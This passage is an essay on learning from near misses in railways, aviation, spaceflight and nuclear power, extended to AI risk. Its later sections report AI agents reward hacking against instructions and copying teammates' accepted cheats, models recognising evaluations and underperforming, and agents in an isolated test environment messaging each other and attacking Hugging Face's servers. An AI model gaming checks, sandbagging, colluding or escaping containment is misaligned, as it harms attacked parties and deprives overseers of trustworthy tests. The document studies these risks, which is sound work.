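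Rating events by severity would keep minor faults from hiding dangerous ones, but only if the ratings are consistent. Statens havarikommisjon for transport found that red signals passed in "serious" incidents fell from 65 in 2010 to 16 in 2011, while those in less serious incidents rose from 49 to 78. The investigators thought this was partly because companies had become better at classifying incidents. The rules told companies to choose the more serious category when in doubt, so as they became more confident, they would have rated fewer incidents as serious even if nothing had changed on the track. On a longer questionnaire the investigators sent out, 29 per cent of the answers left the risk category blank.

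A railway could avoid much of this by calculating severity from recorded facts, such as the train's speed, how far it went past the signal and whether another train was in the section ahead. The nuclear industry's method of weighting events would go further, but analysts would have to update the failure rates whenever the railway added a barrier or drivers changed their habits.

Neither method would have revealed the problem at Alnabru, where no equipment monitored whether staff knew the rule about parking brakes, though an inspector could have found out by asking them.

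## Whether organisations act on their near misses

If an inspector had discovered that nobody at Alnabru knew the parking-brake rule, somebody would still have had to act on the finding. The same is true of near misses. People have to recognise the event as a warning, and the warning has to reach someone able and willing to act on it. Experiments and accident investigations suggest that organisations often fail at this, even when they have plenty of reports.

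### A near miss can look like a success

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University's business school, study near misses, events in which only chance prevented a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional project manager who was in a hurry and launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but some participants read that the mission succeeded, some that the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft kept working by luck, and the rest that the mission failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

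Another of their experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011. Participants controlled a rover on Mars and decided whether to drive on. There was a 95 per cent chance of a severe sandstorm, and a storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving carried a 38 per cent risk of losing the rover. Half the participants learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of them drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

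Taking more risk after a lucky escape can be reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of a storm wrecking a rover's wheels is equally likely to be 40 per cent or 10 per cent, which averages to 25 per cent. After the rover survives three storms, the lower figure looks more likely, and the engineer's estimate should fall to about 17 per cent. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation for their participants' choices, but participants did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability. They felt safer and took more risk even though they still thought the odds were much the same.

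Expertise may not do much to stop near misses from reassuring people. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes experiments with imaginary hurricanes in which both members of the public and experts on risk and natural disasters bought less insurance and were less willing to evacuate after a near miss.

How people hear about a near miss can affect whether they prepare for the next event. Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* that people took fewer precautions if they learned of an earlier hurricane that had done no harm. A near miss with obvious bad consequences did not have this effect. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that people can see the same event as a disaster they avoided or as one that almost happened, and that they are more likely to prepare if they see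 it the second way.

Real decisions may depend less on near misses than these experiments suggest. Dillon cites a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after many people had evacuated. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm only slightly influenced whether people left. Companies also have safety departments and written procedures, which the participants in these experiments lacked.

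### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

NASA made the same mistake despite its procedures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a ring.

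Engineers investigated and concluded that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal the joint. They judged the risk acceptable, and the next flights returned safely. When the damage was worse on later flights, they analysed it and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from their original expectations as normal because nothing bad has followed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that a seal has no safety margin once it erodes in a way its designers never intended.

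Vaughan's normalisation of deviance resembles Amalberti's migration, but the engineers she studied mostly followed the rules. They recorded the O-ring damage, analysed it and presented it at formal reviews. More reporting would therefore have made little difference unless it had changed how they judged the damage.

On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold could stop the rings from sealing. They could not prove it, because their charts included only flights with damage, and some of those had taken place in warm weather. The commission later added the undamaged flights, which is where Hollnagel would have expected the missing evidence to be. Rings had been damaged on only three of the 20 flights with joints at 19°C or warmer, but on all four with joints at 17°C or colder. *Challenger* took off at about 2°C and broke up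 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

NASA made a similar mistake with *Columbia*, which it lost in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that foam had struck shuttles on at least seven earlier launches, and that NASA had been lucky each time.

### How backups can hide a failure

The second ring in each joint made damage to the first seem less serious. In 1982 NASA formally recognised that it could not rely on the second ring as a backup, because pressure at ignition could bend the joint and pull that ring out of contact. Some engineers and managers continued to do so.

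If one safeguard fails and another takes over, nothing bad happens and people may not notice the failure. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, described this weakness of backups in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false alarms involving US nuclear weapons. Tamuz cites him for the point that several layers of protection can hide signs of danger.

Suppose a plant has two alarms, either of which is enough to warn the staff, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. If staff test and repair both every year, the chance that both have failed at the end of a year is 1 in 10,000. If they check only that a warning still sounds, they will notice nothing until both have failed. After ten years without repairs, each alarm has nearly a 10 per cent chance of having failed, and the chance that both have failed is about 1 in 110.

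Two alarms are still safer than one, but to keep the benefit, staff have to test each alarm separately and treat the failure of either as a warning. The nuclear precursor programme treats failures this way when it counts a broken pump as a precursor even though its backup worked.

### Reports about the Boeing 757

Sometimes people recognise a danger but cannot act on it. According to Tamuz, NASA's analysts had noticed reports of skilled pilots almost losing control in the wake of Boeing 757s. A large aircraft leaves spinning columns of air behind it that can roll a smaller one over. Controllers keep aircraft apart to let the wake weaken, but these pilots had been following at the prescribed distance, which meant that the distance itself might be too short. The reports did not reach the right FAA officials until after several accidents.

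Two business jets crashed while following 757s, one at Billings, Montana, in December 1992 and the other at Santa Ana, California, a year later, killing 13 people in total. The FAA increased the required distance behind 757s in 1994. Both crews had been judging their distance from the aircraft ahead by eye, so a longer required distance might not have saved them, but a clear warning about the 757 could have.

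### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was following Route 4, which ran along the Potomac River beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying along the river's east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. The collision happened at 278 feet.

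Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, gave Congress the investigators' full analysis of the DCA midair collision in February 2026. Homendy (2026) explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that controllers kept traffic moving by relying on visual separation, in which pilots say they can see another aircraft and take responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's crew said twice that they could see the jet, but the cockpit recordings indicate that they never knew a collision was coming.

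This reliance on pilots had changed how people worked. An Army instructor admitted that when he knew an aircraft was far away, he sometimes told controllers he could see it before he had found it. Controllers trusted such replies because the arrangement had nearly always worked. The investigators called this normalisation of deviance and cited Vaughan.

The automatic safeguards did not make up for it. The jet's collision-avoidance system warned its crew of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before the collision, but below 900 feet the system is designed not to give instructions to climb or descend. An alarm also sounded in the control tower. In the previous half hour, the same type of alarm had been audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. The investigators cited research suggesting that more than 80 per cent of such alarms are a nuisance, and warned that controllers may stop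 responding to them properly.

Several databases already contained evidence of the danger. The table combines figures from Homendy with an earlier NTSB count that KBIA (2025) reported. The number 85 appears twice by coincidence.

| Source of the data | Period | Close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | Events that pilots considered close calls | 85 |
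| Automatic tracking | October 2021 to December 2024 | Within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
| Automatic tracking | October 2021 to December 2024 | Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 |
| Radar, for Routes 1 and 4 only | January 2018 to February 2025 | Within 1,000 feet | 4,067 |
| Radar, for Routes 1 and 4 only | January 2018 to February 2025 | Within 500 feet | 348 |

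These counts look alarming after a collision, but beforehand, thousands of close passes without an accident could have suggested that the arrangement was safe. A rough calculation in the style of the nuclear precursor programme shows what analysts could have concluded at the time. Suppose that each of the 85 closest encounters in the tracking data had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision. The expected number of collisions over those 39 months would be 0.085, or about one every 38 years. With 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings at the airport in that time, the rate would be about 0.09 collisions per million. ICAO's rate for all fatal accidents in 2025 was 0.11 per million departures. On this assumption, helicopters alone added nearly as much risk to a take-off or landing there as a whole scheduled flight normally carries. The 1 in 1,000 chance is invented, but even a figure several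 times lower would have justified a closer look.

The FAA had the data for this analysis but did not do it. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automatic system flagged 874 events around the airport for review, and reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. They concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule, and a helicopter under visual separation could pass very close to an airliner without breaking one.

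Some of the airport's controllers had identified the danger. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. They repeated the advice in later years, and members of the group recalled never being told why nobody adopted it. They also asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

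The Army knew even less. It had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know that crews often flew too high on these routes. Its brigade safety manager said that nobody had filed a report about a near mid-air collision.

The probable cause in the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, includes the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations, and the system's overreliance on visual separation. The NTSB also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to tell pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

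The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the collision and removed that part of Route 4 from its charts 44 days later, on 14 March 2025. The controllers' proposal dated back to a near miss 12 years before the collision.

### The accident triangle

Many companies expect that reducing minor events will also make major accidents rarer. The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, who estimated in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. He found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury. Diagrams show these figures as a triangle with the most serious events at the top.

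Reducing the events at the bottom will reduce those at the top only if both have the same causes, which the ratios do not show. This assumption is known as the common cause hypothesis. At an oil refinery, for example, better flooring could prevent hundreds of falls without making an explosion less likely. Injury figures at BP's Texas City refinery were improving before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken low injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

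National statistics also suggest that the causes often differ. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, private employers recorded 3.6 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2009 and 2.4 in 2023, a fall of a third. The rate of fatal injuries among all workers was 3.5 per 100,000 in both years. If the triangle held for work as a whole, the death rate should have fallen too. Employers may have become less willing to record minor injuries, which would exaggerate the fall in injuries, but deaths are much harder to hide.

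Some evidence does support Heinrich's hypothesis. In 2004 Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared the causes of near misses, damage and injuries on British railways. Only three of the 21 types of cause they examined differed significantly in how often they appeared at each level of severity. However, a broad category such as poor communication can cover different kinds of event.

The hypothesis is most plausible when minor and major events lie on the same path to an accident. Near Washington, the same route brought helicopters close to airliners in the mild encounters, the serious ones and the collision. Moving the route would have reduced the risk of all three. A company that adds together every kind of near miss has no such reason to expect its worst accidents to decline with the total.

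### Does learning from near misses make people safer?

In *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses* (2023), Nicholas Woodier, a former doctor who became a safety investigator, reviewed 125 articles on health care and 108 on other hazardous industries, published between 2000 and 2022. He also interviewed 17 patient-safety leaders in England and 35 people in aviation, shipping, railways and nuclear power. He found no evidence that learning from near misses had improved patient safety, and only limited evidence that it had made other industries safer. Authors often assumed a benefit because they accepted the common cause hypothesis.

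In an earlier paper from the same project, *Improving Healthcare-System Safety through Near Misses*, Woodier, Burnett and colleagues (2022) found many examples of changes that companies had made after near misses, but only a few studies with evidence that these changes had improved safety.

Near misses may be useful despite the lack of evidence. On airlines and railways, accidents may be too rare to reveal a benefit. Rarity is a weaker explanation in health care, where harm is common enough to measure. Researchers could introduce near-miss programmes in some hospitals before others and compare how often patients receive the wrong drug. But Woodier also found that hospitals had no effective process for managing near misses, so they may have failed to improve because they used the reports poorly.

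### When near-miss programmes work

Defenders of near-miss programmes can make a similar reply about Washington. The controllers used a near miss to identify the right place, the right danger and a remedy that the FAA later adopted. Their warning failed because their superiors did not act on it. This is a good defence of near misses as a source of information, but a weaker one of near-miss programmes, which are supposed to prevent accidents in organisations as they are.

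The most useful programmes, such as the joint scheme at American Airlines, connect the people who understand an event with someone who can make changes. Tamuz describes a hospital that lacked this connection. Its pharmacists carefully recorded the prescribing errors they caught and telephoned the junior doctors to clarify each order, but the pharmacy did not share what it learned from the errors with those doctors or the people training them.

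Everyone involved in a near miss also needs to hear about it. Helicopters near Washington often triggered collision warnings in airliners without the helicopter crews knowing. When one helicopter operator learned that it had been involved in such events, it changed its procedures. The NTSB has asked the FAA to notify those involved promptly, define close encounters objectively, and publish a database of them.

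Leaders influence whether people treat an event as a warning. Peter Madsen, a collaborator of Dillon and Tinsley, found that NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders emphasised both safety and a project's importance, according to BYU News. Dillon's experiments suggest that reports should also describe the harm that almost happened. "The helicopter passed 300 feet from an airliner with 60 passengers" is more likely to lead to action than "separation was maintained visually".

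The safety specialists whom Woodier and colleagues interviewed thought near misses were most useful as one source among several in a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards. They investigated the most dangerous events in depth and looked for trends in the rest. But having such a system is not enough. The FAA had one, and the investigators found that it had neither recognised nor reduced the risk near Washington.

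The same specialists said that it was hard to build momentum for change after a near miss, because serious harm brings more attention and money. This is perhaps the main reason near misses cannot fully replace accidents. They can provide much of the same information, but people are under far less pressure to use it. For example, in November 2024 the FAA rejected calls to require more aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots the positions of others nearby. After the collision, a senior FAA official told investigators that the agency supported wider requirements.

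An organisation can create some of this pressure by deciding in advance what will trigger action. The FAA could have agreed to suspend any helicopter route on which helicopters came within 500 feet of airliners more than once a month. Routes 1 and 4 averaged more than five such encounters a month between them, so at least one would have closed long before 2025. A rule like this would sometimes close a safe route, and police and medical helicopters would have to detour.

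## Whether warning signs can be recognised before the first disaster of their kind

A rule like this works only if someone has picked the right event to count. Close passes between helicopters and airliners are an obvious choice because anyone can imagine a collision. Other warning signs looked harmless until crashes showed where they led. Before researchers discovered microbursts, a pilot whose airspeed suddenly rose on approach had little reason to expect it to collapse moments later. If a type of disaster has never happened, people have to recognise its early signs without past accidents to show where they lead.

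### The aviation paradox

John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that tests and calculations alone cannot show that a complex machine will almost never fail. Regulators approve each new airliner before it carries passengers, but in his view this gives a misleading impression that engineers can establish safety in advance.

The US regulator requires each safety-critical system on an airliner to average more than a billion hours before failing. Testing one system for that long would take over 114,000 years, and testing a thousand at once would still take more than a century. Engineers therefore test the components and multiply their failure rates, as nuclear analysts do.

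Downer objects that both parts of this method rest on judgements that nobody can fully check. A test has to resemble real use in every way that matters, and engineers cannot list all of those ways. They test whether a jet engine can survive swallowing a bird by firing birds into it from a cannon. The birds are freshly killed because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still argue about which birds to use, how many and at what speed. The multiplication is also open to doubt because a flock of birds can hit two engines at once, so the engines' failures are not independent. Such doubts matter a great deal to the claim that an engine fails once in a billion hours, though they hardly affect the claim that it usually works.

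Yet airliners have proved about as reliable as the calculations predicted. Downer's explanation is that regulators in practice rely on the record of earlier aircraft. A new airliner closely resembles older ones that have already made millions of flights. Manufacturers adopted computerised flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. They also learn from each failure. In the 1950s, cracks at the corners of the windows destroyed two De Havilland Comets. Pressure tests had missed this weakness. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since, and the lesson still applies because the basic design has changed so little.

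Downer contrasts this with Concorde, which had an unusual wing, new alloys and more than twice the speed of other airliners. Concorde had no fatal accident until the crash near Paris in 2000, but that record was weak evidence that it was safe, because it made only about 50,000 flights before it retired. One crash is not much evidence either, but if the true rate had been one crash in a million flights, there would have been only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing any in that many flights.

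Cautious design still requires judgement. The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that had been in service for fifty years. Two MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after new software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. Regulators could not tell from the long record of older 737s how much that one change mattered.

Nuclear regulators have far less experience to draw on. By Downer's estimate, even if the roughly 400 commercial reactors operating in 2011 had all run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would have accumulated only about a tenth of the hours needed to confirm the required reliability. Reactor designs also vary widely, and manufacturers adapt each plant to its site. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that the reactors there were unlike others. Downer points out that if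 an accident at one plant is irrelevant to the rest, that plant's accident-free years are irrelevant to them too.

### What reactor analysts foresaw

The best reply to Downer comes from nuclear power. In 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT (not Jens Rasmussen). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system. A fault tree traces an accident back to its possible causes. An event tree starts with a first fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each barrier according to whether it holds.

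The study correctly found that small leaks, routine disturbances and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which designers and regulators had concentrated on. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and coolant slowly escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The study had also traced what would happen if a plant lost all its electrical power, which caused the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011.

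The study was much less successful at estimating how often such accidents would happen. Its main estimate was one core meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper limit of about one in 3,300. Downer cites estimates based on the historical record, which range from one in 1,300 to one in 3,600. For 400 reactors, the study's main figure implies a meltdown about every 50 years, while a rate of one in 3,000 implies one every seven or eight. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl's design was very different from theirs. But a 1978 review found that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and the Commission stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable two months before Three Mile Island.

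The analysts had also judged that earthquakes and floods added little to the risk. According to Downer, Fukushima's safety assessments contained the same kind of mistake. They underestimated tsunamis and treated the backup generators as independent, although one wave could flood several of them.

The reactor analysts were therefore better at finding paths to an accident than at estimating how likely those paths were. To recognise a precursor, people mainly need to know the path. The study had already given the industry reason to take the stuck valve at another plant seriously, but the lesson of that near miss never reached Three Mile Island.

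A low estimate can also make people less prepared. In 1957 the US study WASH-740 examined how much harm a major accident could do. Downer argues that regulators stopped looking closely at this question after 1975 because they considered such accidents too unlikely. Evacuation plans dealt mainly with small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima the Commission's fallout models reached only 50 miles. He recommends that regulators study the consequences of a disaster even when they believe it is improbable.

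### What carries over to AI

Reactor analysts could find the paths to a meltdown because they understood the physics. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and it melts if nothing carries the heat away. Cooling has to fail whatever starts the accident, so the analysts could work backwards from that failure. Analysts have no equivalent starting point for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that the nuclear method assumes analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail, which limits how directly the method can be used for AI.

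It describes an adapted method in which assessors search systematically for hazards and trace how each could lead from a property of the system to harm in society. They then place the risk in a broad band and record their assumptions, rather than try to derive an exact probability from past failures. Giving up the exact probability probably matters little, given how the reactor study's figures turned out.

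Unlike engine makers, AI developers can run thousands of identical copies of a model at once, so they can quickly collect the three million trials that the rule of three requires for a one-in-a-million claim. But the difficulty Downer raised about birds applies here too, because three million harmless conversations are poor evidence of how an agent would behave in control of a power grid. The record also becomes less relevant whenever the developer replaces the model.

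Some warning signs may also look like ordinary work. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* uses the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Each satisfactory answer can widen the gap, while severe failures may be too rare to correct it. An office might stop checking an AI's summaries after a thousand good ones, and no single day would look like a near miss. The paper proposes this as a framework and doesn't measure how common the problem is.

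### Provoking the feared step

Developers can also deliberately produce warning signs, or artificial precursors. They choose a step that a disaster might require, try to provoke it under controlled conditions and measure how often it happens. NASA's pilots did something similar when they flew into microbursts on purpose, but crashes had already shown that microbursts were deadly. AI researchers have to start instead from a theory about how the disaster would happen.

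In return, they get a comparison group, which near misses rarely provide. They can change one thing, keep the rest the same and see what difference it makes.

### AI help for laboratory novices

One feared path to catastrophe is that AI could give untrained people the skills to make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested part of this path in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

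Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that represented stages in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and had no instruction except safety training. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The AI group usually did somewhat better on individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

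The two groups had similar completion rates, but the trial was poorly placed to detect a difference between them. The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few participants did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but it cannot rule out a smaller effect that would still matter.

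The trial is even less informative about the risk of a catastrophe. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, so a real attempt would be harder in some ways. But a determined attacker might have more skill, more time and a better model. The trial also measured the average effect on beginners, whereas if many people tried, the danger would depend on the most capable few. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. In an October 2026 reply quoted in the blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had seen "concerning results" in its own trials of AI help in biology. He gave no figures there, so readers cannot tell whether the difference from Hong and colleagues' results comes from newer models, more skilled participants or easier tasks.

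The trial also showed that experts had misjudged the barriers. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it, both far too high. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult without a teacher, but it was fairly easy, while assembling DNA was much harder than expected. Analysts who want to apply the nuclear precursor calculations to this path now have measurements for some of its steps.

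### Cheating that spreads between agents

Misbehaviour could also spread from one AI agent to others. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), using a mild form of misbehaviour called reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting the correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

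Agents in teams could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether each had been accepted, and this record strongly affected the agents' behaviour.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, with the record still empty | 33% |
| The record showed only honest work | 4% |
| The record showed a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| The record showed a cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

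Vaid traced the high rate of cheating when the record was empty to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 cheated.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 11 per cent of agents cheated in the next round and 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 per cent cheated after three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This last comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with the shared record, because after the first round Vaid no longer controlled which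 agents had cheating neighbours.

These results are an AI example of the problem Downer illustrated with a flock of birds, that failures may not be independent. Suppose that bad code gets through only if three agents in a row all cheat. If each cheats independently 7 per cent of the time, this happens about once in 2,900 cases. But if the second and third agents see that the previous agent's cheating was accepted, and copy it 94 per cent of the time, it happens in about 6 per cent of cases, or 180 times as often. A company that tested its agents one at a time and multiplied their cheating rates would badly underestimate the risk.

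Cheating on a programming test is far from a catastrophe. To connect the two, analysts would need to know whether agents also copy more serious violations, what those agents could damage, and how often the remaining safeguards would fail. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks. The spread was also limited. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record was empty. But the rate was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

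Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, described similar behaviour in an experiment in which 100 of Google DeepMind's agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grading, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Fourteen per cent of the agents cheated, although their instructions forbade it, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

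The result also depends on the model and the test, so a model that behaves perfectly in one set of tests may still misbehave in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the same model cheated 4.1 per cent of the time in a separate benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent.

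### Systems that can recognise a test

A machine run by software may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a jet engine reacts to a bird in the same way whether or not engineers are watching. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the standard test would not have exposed this. Researchers found the first evidence by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

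An AI model might behave differently when tested even if nobody programmed it to. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, and it thinks this may happen more often than researchers can detect. A model might also perform below its real ability, which would make it look less dangerous than it is.

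A good test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model may have recognised the test. Suppose that 1 in 10 models has a dangerous fault, and that a test catches the fault 95 per cent of the time when the model does not recognise the test, but never when it does.

| Share of faulty models that recognise the test | Chance that a model which passes is faulty |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| Half | 5.5% |
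| All | 10% |

In the last row, passing the test provides no information. Repeating the test does not solve the problem either. If half of the faulty models recognise the test, a model that passes ten times in a row still has about a 5 per cent chance of being faulty, because the faulty models that recognise the test will pass it every time.

Researchers learn more from a failed test than from a passed one, though they still have to ask whether the model would have acted the same way if it had believed the situation was real. Comparisons like Vaid's are also less vulnerable to agents recognising the test, because both groups faced the same programming problem, and in some experiments only the label on the cheat differed. In those experiments, recognition could explain the difference between the groups only if the label changed how often agents recognised the test or how they responded when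 they did.

Developers can make their tests more realistic, which Anthropic says it is trying to do. They can also monitor ordinary use, much as researchers measured emissions from Volkswagen's cars on the road. But such monitoring cannot safely reveal whether a model would cause a catastrophe if it had the chance.

### A low risk that depends on limited abilities

AI companies have to combine all this evidence into an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It claims, among other things, that experience with earlier models makes a severe hidden problem unlikely in the new ones. Downer thinks this kind of argument works for airliners. But the report lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they become larger,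 which would make older models a poor guide.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

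The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or cut the review, but removed nothing.

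A model's limited ability protects against catastrophe, but that protection disappears as models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe if it could, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is able to. The combined risk is 1 in 10,000. If its successor has the same tendencies but a 1 in 2 chance of being able to, the risk rises to 1 in 20. A low risk estimate for one model may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from the next.

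A short record of safe use has the same weakness. In an earlier review of the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) based part of its confidence on several weeks of public use without a major incident. This record is some evidence about Opus 4.6 but much weaker evidence about a more capable model.

Anthropic also sets early warning thresholds, which are meant to show that a danger is approaching. One concerns AI that speeds up research, including research on AI itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Radar can record when a helicopter comes within 500 feet of an airliner, but how much an AI has sped up research has to be estimated,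 so the company and its reviewers can disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed.

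## What the AI incidents of 2026 taught, and who must report such events

After an AI system misbehaves, investigators can study what it did instead of forecasting what it might do. The best-documented case so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's account is 37 pages long. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day.

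### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and use security flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone on one task, without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of the company's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

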